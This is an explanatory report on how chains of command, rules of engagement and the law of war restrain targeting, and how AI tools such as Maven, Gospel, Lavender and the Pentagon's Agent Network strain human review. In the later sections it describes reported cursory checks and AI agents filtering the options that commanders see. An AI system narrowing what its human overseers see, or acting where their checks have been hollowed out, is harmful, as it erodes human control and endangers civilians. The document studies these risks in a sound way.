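# Chains of command, rules of engagement and the law of war in AI-accelerated targeting

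## How do command, rules of engagement and the law of war restrain an attack?

States control their armed forces' use of violence mainly through chains of command, rules of engagement and the law of war. A chain of command runs from a government through its generals to the crew that releases a bomb, and every commander in it answers for their subordinates. Rules of engagement (ROE) are the orders that set when, where, against whom and on whose authority those forces may use force. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL) or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a conflict fight, regardless of who started it.

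Command, rules of engagement and the law of war all developed around human decision-makers. Armed forces now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank possible targets, including, according to press accounts, in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Some weapons can select and strike a target with no further human action. Lawyers, officers and diplomats disagree about how to respond. Some think existing law and command are adequate, while others want to rebuild oversight inside armed forces or adopt a binding treaty. Much of the argument depends on how a staff approves an ordinary strike, so this section starts with one that involves no AI.

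### One air strike through the targeting cycle

Suppose a NATO force is at war, and its analysts suspect that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds enemy rockets. The force would decide whether to bomb it through the targeting cycle, a staff process that starts with the commander's aims, moves through target development and approval, and ends with the strike and its assessment. *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), NATO's guidance for commanders and their staffs, divides the cycle into six phases.

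Phase one comes before anyone has looked at the warehouse. The member governments, sitting as the North Atlantic Council, approve the ROE and the broad categories of target that the force may attack. The commander of the joint task force, who runs the campaign, turns this political direction into objectives. An annex to the operation plan then lists which officers may approve which strikes. If the governments leave weapons stores out of the approved categories, the force may not attack the warehouse.

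In phase two, target development, intelligence analysts identify and locate the warehouse, work out what it does and why it matters to the enemy, and put the evidence in an electronic folder. Colleagues check the folder's accuracy, and a legal adviser reviews the target. An analyst who finds the evidence weak can hold the case at this stage until the evidence improves. A Target Validation Board then decides whether the warehouse is a valid target. The commander or a delegate chairs the board, which includes operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board may reject the target or accept it with a restriction, such as a ban on striking by day. It may also find that the warehouse belongs on the no-strike list, the register of places that law or policy protects. NATO gives the example of a church, which can lose that protection if the enemy uses it exclusively to store weapons. If the Council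 put the church on the list, however, the force needs approval to remove it before attacking.

In phase three, targeteers match the target to a weapon by comparing munitions, delivery methods and times of day. Certified analysts estimate the likely civilian casualties and damage, using a method NATO borrows from the United States. They can send the plan back for a smaller bomb or a later hour. If no option brings the estimate within the level that the commander may approve, the staff must refer the strike upward or drop it. NATO treats the estimate as an aid and leaves the commander who holds the authority to engage to judge whether the strike is lawful.

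That commander decides in phase four, by approving a prioritised list that serves as a formal order to the air, land and sea components, and can remove the warehouse from it. The lawyer has less power than outsiders tend to assume. Under NATO's doctrine, commanders are responsible for targeting and legal advisers support them, so a lawyer who objects must persuade the commander to stop the strike. Staffs must keep formal records of decisions and the advice behind them, especially in phases two and four, so the objection goes on record. Contributing countries can also attach caveats, which the component commands must take into account.

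In phase five, the air component adds the warehouse to its daily tasking order and a crew flies the mission. The crew sees the site as it is that day. If people are queuing outside for bread, the crew has to hold fire or call back for a new decision, because approval from above does not relieve anyone lower down of their own legal duties. But a crew at altitude knows mostly what is in the target folder. NATO asks those who carry out an attack to rely on the facts they have and those they should reasonably have obtained.

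In phase six, assessment, analysts estimate the damage to the warehouse and anything near it, and a tracking mechanism records civilian casualties. The staff then recommends either striking again or removing the target from the list. The findings inform the next targeting cycle.

The process so far is deliberate targeting, in which the force plans against targets it already knows and has validated, usually over days or longer. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, which usually means the present 24 hours and can mean the next few minutes. If a rocket launcher drives out of a barn, for example, the staff works through a shorter chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. To fix the launcher is to establish its identity and exact position. The restraints apply in the "target" step, when the staff clears the attack against the collateral damage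 limits, the ROE and the risk to friendly forces, and an officer gives final approval. The American manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) also breaks dynamic targeting into steps that begin with "find". The legal checks are formally the same as for the warehouse, but in practice a few people on watch make them in one sitting, and NATO accepts that the most urgent targets may call for a higher level of risk. Engagements in close combat and in self-defence are faster still and fall outside the cycle.

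### The legal rules

Most of the rules that the lawyer applies to the warehouse are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the official text in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). By April 2010, 169 states were parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have never joined. Those three are still bound by customary law, which develops from what states do because they believe the law requires it, so it matters which of the Protocol's rules are also custom.

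| Rule | Articles | What it requires | Custom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and at military objectives | Yes |
| Presumption in doubt | 50(1), 52(3) | In doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and presume that a home, school or place of worship has no military use | Disputed |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Launch no attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Yes |
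| Precautions in attack | 57 | Verify targets, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel an attack that proves unlawful | Yes, in its core duties |
| Weapons review | 36 | Determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law in some or all circumstances | Disputed |
| Commanders' duties | 86, 87 | Prevent, suppress and report breaches; make sure subordinates know the law; start disciplinary or criminal action where appropriate | Yes, in substance |

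Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse that held rockets last month but is now empty may meet neither condition. Article 51 also forbids bombing clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were a single target.

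Under the proportionality rule, the lawfulness of a strike depends on what the commander could reasonably foresee, because the rule's key words are "expected" and "anticipated". A terrible result does not by itself prove a breach. The treaty gives no figure for "excessive", so someone has to weigh lives against military advantage without a common unit.

Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to confirm that the target is military. NATO reads "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances and the information reasonably available. The amount of checking that the law requires therefore depends on the time and sensors available. A board with a week to review a warehouse must check it more thoroughly than a watch officer with four minutes to assess a launcher.

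When NATO issued its doctrine in 2021, the United States entered a reservation stating that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status and that requiring one might demand more certainty than combat allows. In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual. Its release on the revision describes a legal duty to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, called this a reversal. The new text, as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, makes the presumption a "starting point" for a commander's good-faith judgement, and a footnote qualifies it further. The American rule may still differ from the treaty. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt is considered a civilian, whereas the American presumption gives way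 once the information "indicates" a military objective. Neither text specifies how much information is needed to overcome the presumption.

On weapons review, states disagree about whether Article 36 reflects custom, though the United States carries out such reviews under its own regulations.

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their effective control, even if they did not order those crimes.

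### What rules of engagement add, and what holds the system together

Rules of engagement (ROE) can forbid a strike that satisfies every article in the table. Tobias Vestner's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024) describes ROE as the means by which armed forces translate political aims, military strategy and legal requirements into rules for a particular operation. Military lawyers usually write the ROE, which can set conditions on particular weapons, require warnings, permit or forbid attacks on certain kinds of objective, and specify which commander must authorise what. ROE usually also specify who, at each level, may change those limits as events develop. Few soldiers see the full document, but many carry a card with a simplified version.

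If the warehouse holds a great many rockets and the staff expects a strike to kill two civilians, a lawyer might well find the strike proportionate. The ROE could still reserve any strike with expected civilian deaths to the most senior commander, or rule out large bombs inside the town, because the governments fear losing an ally or the goodwill of the townspeople. NATO says that targeting guidance may be more restrictive than IHL for policy reasons, but never more permissive. ROE can also be enforced more quickly because they are orders, and an officer who ignores them faces discipline even if the strike was not a war crime.

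The law sets the outer limit on an attack, ROE set a tighter one within it, and command makes people keep to both. Article 43 of the Protocol requires a party's armed forces to answer to a command responsible for its subordinates' conduct, and to have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of armed conflict. The law depends mostly on the chain of command for enforcement, because battlefields have no police force and international courts hear few cases, years after the events.

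This system relies on people who understand what they are doing, who can refuse, and whom a court or a commander can punish. Under the treaty, an attack must stop when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, which means apparent to someone. Article 85 limits its gravest category of breach to wilful acts, and for indiscriminate attacks it also requires that the attacker know the civilian harm will be excessive. ROE depend on a reader who can recognise a case the drafters did not foresee and refer it up the chain of command. Discipline depends on people having a career or liberty to lose.

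That picture is idealised even without AI. No one involved in the warehouse strike knows everything about it. The analyst does not see the street on the day, and the crew has not read the raw intelligence. Staffs made terrible mistakes long before they used software. The townspeople are protected because several people in turn have a chance to say no, each with enough time and knowledge to use it.

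### Systems that advise and systems that strike

Software can enter this process through an AI decision-support system or an autonomous weapon system, which Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute compare in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025). An AI decision-support system finds, ranks or describes possible targets, or proposes actions, for people to decide on. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons.

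A decision-support system could have contributed to nearly every stage of the warehouse strike. It might have flagged the building, suggested the munition, mapped the neighbouring houses, or assessed the damage afterwards. Blanchard and Bruun think that only its use in setting a campaign's overall goals is still more aspiration than fact. Such systems can also nominate people as targets by comparing their patterns of life with those of suspected fighters. An autonomous weapon operates only in the execution phase. Its users decide beforehand what kind of target to attack, where and for how long, such as rocket launchers inside a given area for the next two hours, and the weapon turns that general decision into a particular strike.

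The two systems also fail differently. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a school bus for a launcher, it attacks the bus unless something intervenes. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the reputation for relative safety that this extra step has given decision-support systems. From a case study of reported Israeli use since October 2023, they argue that such systems already help identify, select and nominate targets, and could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. How much protection the extra step provides depends on what the person does with the output, which the definition of a decision-support system does not specify.

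Changing a system's mode can also change which category it belongs to. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's configuration, its ROE and the command over it can determine its category. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a push to put AI into weapons without agreement inside the Pentagon on what "autonomous weapons" means.

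Two phrases describe the degree of human control. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts and a person can stop it. A Patriot operator is in the loop in manual mode, and on the loop in auto-fire mode if he or she is watching and can override the system. Decision-support systems have a human in the loop almost by definition, since a person acts on their output, but the term doesn't indicate how long that person looked at the output or how much he or she knew.

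Official usage is shifting as well. The American military revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg News report that June, carried as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, and looks ahead to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, because an officer who approves a strike proposed by software is in the loop in the ordinary sense but did not initiate the action. The only edition the public can read dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot check which sense the new doctrine adopts.

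## What does AI speed up in targeting, and when does speed matter?

An officer who approves a strike proposed by software relies on the software's work at several earlier steps. In the American armed forces, much of that work now runs through one platform, the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, is the most detailed public account and draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

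### From sensor data to a strike order

The first step AI speeds up in target development is gathering data. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Analysts also had to check radar, intercepted signals and satellite pictures in separate systems, and sometimes on printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that assembling the data took 97 per cent of their time, leaving 3 per cent for analysis. Maven puts the feeds on a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

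Computer-vision models search imagery for vehicles, buildings and weapons. On Maven's display, yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Analysts remain responsible for confirming the labels. If the model recognises a warehouse, someone still has to establish whether it currently holds rockets.

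Israel's Lavender system reportedly matches people to the patterns of known fighters, while its Gospel system proposes buildings as targets. Public accounts of Maven mostly describe it detecting objects. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that its large language models, which produce and analyse text, can also take in thousands of detections and identify patterns across time.

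When the staff matches targets to weapons, Maven ranks the available aircraft or artillery and lets the user compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work had previously involved eight or nine systems.

Air strike planning is less automated. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) doubt that AI can reliably do weaponeering, which means choosing the munition and method that will produce the intended damage. They are more hopeful about using AI to allocate aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers among hundreds of missions, because parcel companies already solve similar problems every day.

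The language models also help with drafting. Palantir's tools let users ask questions in ordinary English, analyse documents they upload and build their own assistants. People familiar with Maven told the BBC that language models helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. Such a report can influence a decision as much as the original detection, because a busy commander may read little else.

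Once a person approves an artillery strike, Maven can send the target data and fire orders directly to the guns' control system. Air power moves more slowly, with a standard cycle of 72 hours for planning a day's missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no AI system that manages the whole cycle. One of them saw how much the cycle's length frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

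Slow methods also carry risks. Planners have done much of the coordination in spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different headquarters. If one officer moves a building to the no-strike list while another works from yesterday's file, an attack on it may still go ahead. A shared, live list would reduce that risk. After a strike, users can watch its effects through Maven's feeds, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect language models to speed up the reading of mission reports.

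### Maven's spread and the new agents

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a senior Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Many of these people do not work on targets, since Maven is also used for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

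In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it a stable place in the defence budget. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) carried the Reuters report of his letter.

The language model inside Maven, originally Anthropic's Claude, has changed during the same period. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

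Accounts conflict on when the military stopped using Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had moved to other models "months ago", and that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In October, several people told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude a week earlier, including in operations against Iran. A Pentagon official then said its use had ended, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. A change of model matters to the staff because the new one may make different mistakes even though the interface looks the same.

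On 25 June 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (DOW), announced Agent Network, a project to build AI agents. These are programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a prompt for each one. The department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". It also states that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets.

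The Pentagon's Agent Network will first be used for military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, says the project will eventually extend "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. According to the June release, the network will be tested during development and fielding, but the release names no operation in which commanders have used it.

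An analyst using Maven's map can start the process by choosing where to look. With an agent, the software would start it, by scanning constantly and selecting what to bring to the commander's attention. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, calls the danger a "triage trap", in which the software determines which options the commander sees. The commander can reject a bad option but may never learn of a better one that the agent left out. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, also notes continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

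### Weapons that complete the attack

With Maven, people carry out the attack itself, using their own weapons. In Ukraine, Ukrainian forces use some drones in combat that complete the last part of the attack themselves, largely because of jamming. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by radio, and the link often fails close to the target. With terminal guidance, the pilot locks on to a vehicle in the video, and image-tracking software steers the drone the rest of the way.

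A drone of this kind is not an autonomous weapon under the definition given earlier, because a person selected the target. The pilot may still be unable to call off the attack if a civilian car pulls alongside the target. A drone could look identical from outside and be an autonomous weapon if its software can search for another vehicle after losing the first, because the software is then selecting targets too.

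Ukraine is also using battlefield data to train targeting models in Delta, its command-and-control platform, as its defence minister confirmed in March 2026 (Küsters and Conradie, 2026). Their paper, *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, also cites President Zelensky's report that Ukrainian forces took a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. Russian unmanned systems strike about 300 targets a day, according to a CSIS analysis relayed by SoylentNews. These figures show that both armies rely heavily on unmanned machines, but not how much the machines decide, because a vehicle that a soldier drives by remote control is also unmanned.

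Loitering munitions circle over an area until they find something to attack. With many of them, an operator watches the video and chooses the target. Israel's Harpy, a decades-old design, is an autonomous weapon because it homes in on radar signals without further approval.

American forces are at an earlier stage with swarms, in which many drones coordinate with one another. Stanley (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in May, in *Written Statement for the Record*, that the Pentagon was testing a "semi-autonomous" swarm programme called Swarm Forge. In December 2025 an experimental drone released smaller ones from its wings during an exercise at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. The Department of Defense said the purpose was sensing across the battlefield, a much more limited role than choosing targets autonomously.

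### Reaction time and volume

Officials use "speed" to mean both reaction time, the delay between detecting a target and acting on it, and volume, the number of targets a force handles in a day. The best-known claims about Maven mix the two, and one of those claims is actually about staffing.

| Reported figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting timelines cut "from days into seconds" | Stanley | Reaction time |
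| Synchronising targeting across Central Command cut "from weeks to hours" | Stanley | Planning time |
| 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | Tom's Hardware | Volume of proposals |
| 20 people matching a cell of 2,000 | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco | Staff needed |
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran, ten times what was possible before | CSIS | Volume of strikes |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran | Harper | Volume of strikes |

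Most of these numbers come from officials who run or promote the system, and none measures how often it was wrong. The staffing figure comes from Army exercises, which matched the pace of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war but put no real civilians at risk. The air planning cycle still takes 72 hours on paper, so "seconds" can only describe part of the process. CSIS also reports an anonymous official's estimate that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. We can't multiply the two gains without knowing which tasks the official meant.

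Faster software also changes which step takes the most time. Suppose a target takes ten hours of data-gathering and two hours of judgement. If software makes the gathering ten times faster, the total drops to three hours, and judgement rises from a sixth of the time to two-thirds. The human check still takes two hours, but it is now the obvious place to cut more time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list this pressure to cut people and time among the risks of such systems. They warn that leaders who see how quickly the software moves information may underestimate what judgement requires.

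More staff can review more targets, but they can't add time when a decision is urgent. If each target needs half an hour of review, 1,000 targets a day require 21 teams working around the clock, which is expensive but possible. If a missile will land in four minutes, more teams don't help. A force that strikes 1,000 targets a day with very short checks has therefore made a choice about staffing, even if its commanders experience it as a lack of time.

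War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That is the average interval between strikes, which equals the time per decision only if a single team handles the targets one at a time. Several teams can work at once, and they may have examined many of the targets weeks earlier. Actual reviews could have been much longer than 86 seconds, or shorter.

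The pace in Iran also varied. Terrill reports more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. If about 1,000 of those came on the first day, the next three days averaged about 330 each, close to the 38-day average of about 340. A first day at three times the later rate suggests that much of the target list existed before the war began.

### Does the enemy set the pace?

Advocates of a faster tempo argue that the side that acts first keeps the initiative. The American Air Force colonel John Boyd described combat as a repeating loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. A force that completes the loop sooner leaves its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. Stanley told Congress that "decision advantage" is essential to keeping American military superiority. In a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that AI can do in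 seconds work that took hours or days, while humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

Speed matters partly because a launcher that survives can fire again at troops or cities. Stanley noted that Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. Faster tools may also help with checking. The revised American targeting doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, anticipates that AI will compare data from several platforms to corroborate what the force has collected. Similarly, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that staff planning ammunition supplies could use the time saved to respond sooner or to review the plan more carefully.

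The doctrine goes further, stating that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Whether an enemy's speed requires full autonomy depends on what the force is shooting at.

The argument for speed is strongest in defence against missiles and drones. The attacker decides when they arrive, and a large salvo can leave too little time for a person to approve each interception. Air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis have therefore had automatic modes since the 1980s. The target is also usually an unmanned object on a threatening course, so identifying it is a narrower problem than determining whether a house contains fighters. But an automatic system can still shoot down an airliner by mistake.

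A mobile launcher is a harder case because the enemy does set a deadline and may drive the launcher away within minutes. But much of the delay comes from finding it, passing on its position and choosing a weapon. If AI shortens those steps, the officer has more time to check what is parked beside the launcher. The deadline justifies fast support for the officer's decision, but only sometimes justifies letting a machine make it. The jammed drone in Ukraine is also under enemy pressure, but its pilot needs terminal guidance mainly because the link has failed, which has little to do with speed.

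The argument for speed is weak for fixed buildings on a list prepared before a war. A headquarters stays in place, and analysts have months to study it, however fast an opponent's software is. The United States and Israel also chose the day they attacked Iran.

A force has good reason to fly many missions in one night, because opening strikes have to land close together, before commanders scatter and air defences react. But it can validate the targets earlier. Targets validated early need a second check, because a building's use can change while it is on the list. The force can schedule that check before it gives the order to attack.

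The better military argument for speed against fixed targets is volume. A country that can strike 1,000 useful targets a day has an advantage over one that can strike 100, especially in a long war between large armies. A War on the Rocks article accepts that Western forces must match their adversaries' capabilities as "a baseline requirement", and calls the competitive argument "not necessarily wrong" but incomplete. It calls for faster targeting together with redesigned oversight. The need to match an enemy's output can justify buying better software and training more analysts, but it does not determine how long each analyst should spend on a target.

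Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, objects to the volume of strikes, arguing that companies sell precision but deliver "killing at scale". She notes that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days in Iran, more than the campaign against Islamic State hit in its first six months. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI, because Iran has far more military sites than Islamic State had and two air forces attacked it at once. It does show how many decisions a modern air campaign can require within a few days, in a war whose start date the attackers chose.

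## Can people check machine-generated targets at this pace?

Suppose a force plans to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about as many as American forces struck on the first day in Iran, and wants an analyst to spend two hours on each. That would take 2,000 hours of work, which would require 84 people working all 24 hours or 250 people each working an eight-hour shift. At 20 seconds per target, one person could review all 1,000 in under six hours.

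| Review time per target | Work for 1,000 targets | People needed, working without a break for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1, with most of the day to spare |
| 3 minutes | 50 hours | 3 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 84 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 hours | 209 |

A large armed force can find 250 analysts if it trains them in time, and it needs fewer on the day of the strikes if it validated its planned targets in advance. Checking is harder for a force that has used up its prepared targets and wants hundreds of new ones every week. The Israeli military reached that point in Gaza soon after October 2023, and the shortest and longest review times in the table come from accounts of its targeting after that.

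### What Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" reportedly do

Israeli intelligence had long kept a "target bank" of precise locations in Gaza and Lebanon. According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources before a senior officer and a military lawyer validated it. When the bank ran low early in the war, the army turned to Gospel, known in Hebrew as Habsora.

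Gospel proposes buildings and other sites as targets by combining hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social media. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide their digging, and did a week's work in 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 a day. An analyst vets the proposals, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank.

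The Lavender software scores almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. The army trained it on data about known members, and it looks for the same features in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and lists such features, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

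Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. This method trains software on data about people whom the army already suspects of membership and a much larger group whose status nobody has confirmed. The software has no confirmed civilians to learn from, so it can easily treat an innocent habit as suspicious.

Lavender ranks people by score, and officers set the minimum score that makes someone a potential target. If they lower it, the list grows to include people who resemble known fighters less closely.

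"Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people already marked and alerts an officer when one of those people enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm further technical details.

### The officers' account and the army's reply

Abraham's article relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They said that before October 2023 the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after a long process of building a case against each one. It then decided to make every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such strikes, whatever his rank. Intelligence staff did not know who most of the junior members were, so they used Lavender to identify them.

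About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then gave officers general approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to look at the intelligence behind a name. Four of the officers said the system had marked about 37,000 people. That number is a peak count of potential targets, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

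For suspected junior militants, the officers said, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man. The military wings have no women, so a female voice on the phone meant the software had made a mistake. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". A separate check compared expected civilian deaths with a limit the army had set in advance.

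The check for a male voice could catch very few of Lavender's mistakes, because most of the people Lavender wrongly marked were men. They included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and men who shared a name and nickname with a militant. B. said most mistakes arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. "Where's Daddy?" would not expose that mistake, because it also tracks the phone. An officer who saw both systems identify the same man might take this as confirmation, although both relied on the same wrong link between a number and a person.

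B.'s figures suggest that a shortage of time does not fully explain the short check, since sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes. He may have spent the rest of his shift on other work, but the protocol did not require him to take longer. Another officer defended the short check, saying that verifying a junior militant was not worth the time and staff. B. also described pressure from superiors, who shouted for more targets, and said that on days when too few people scored high enough, the army attacked at a lower threshold. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

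The 10 per cent error rate describes one sample at one time, and the share of mistakes probably rose whenever the threshold fell. The definition of a member was also loose. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the staff who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified members.

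The Israeli military denies most of this. In a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. Army directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and staff to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually. UPI (2024) reported that a few days after the article appeared, the army spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information.

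The army's denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with what its officers said before the war. In February 2023, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200 gave a talk about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Abraham reports him as saying that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another tool based on the same technology.

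The rest of the army's reply is harder to test because it sets out what the directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both could be accurate if staff under pressure skipped an examination that the directives required. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two accounts are partly compatible, in that both describe software that gathers and combines data, but that they disagree about whether an analyst then examined the result properly.

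### What later reporting and scholarship added

The Washington Post's investigation supports the claim that the army cut back its checks, but the review times it reports are mostly much longer than 20 seconds. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock, and vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army reduced the human-derived intelligence needed to validate a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier told the paper that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. That person accepted halving the work in wartime but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

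Two separate investigations therefore describe reviewers checking only the target's sex, although both rely on anonymous sources, who may overlap. The figure of 37,000 and the 90 per cent result have weaker support, since they come from +972's sources and no published document confirms them. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The army has not let outsiders examine the systems (Sylvia, 2025). It is not known how common the 20-second review was.

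*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the early reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect", citing the Post's investigation. It also argues that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. The Post's reporting only partly supports the first claim, since it describes reviews that lasted hours but also attacks with no corroboration. The second claim is more persuasive because, even on B.'s account, commanders knew roughly how often the software was wrong and decided how much checking to require.

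Other reporting found mistakes that entered the process before anyone reviewed a target. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), describes profiles that list a person's calls with times, names and numbers. An analyst has to take an extra step to hear the original audio or read a translation. The army says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but one intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. An officer also said the system had flagged a group of high-school students as potential fighters. The only evidence in their files was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which was an exam list with at least 1,000 names. He discovered this because he looked at the evidence, a step not required by the protocol that B. described.

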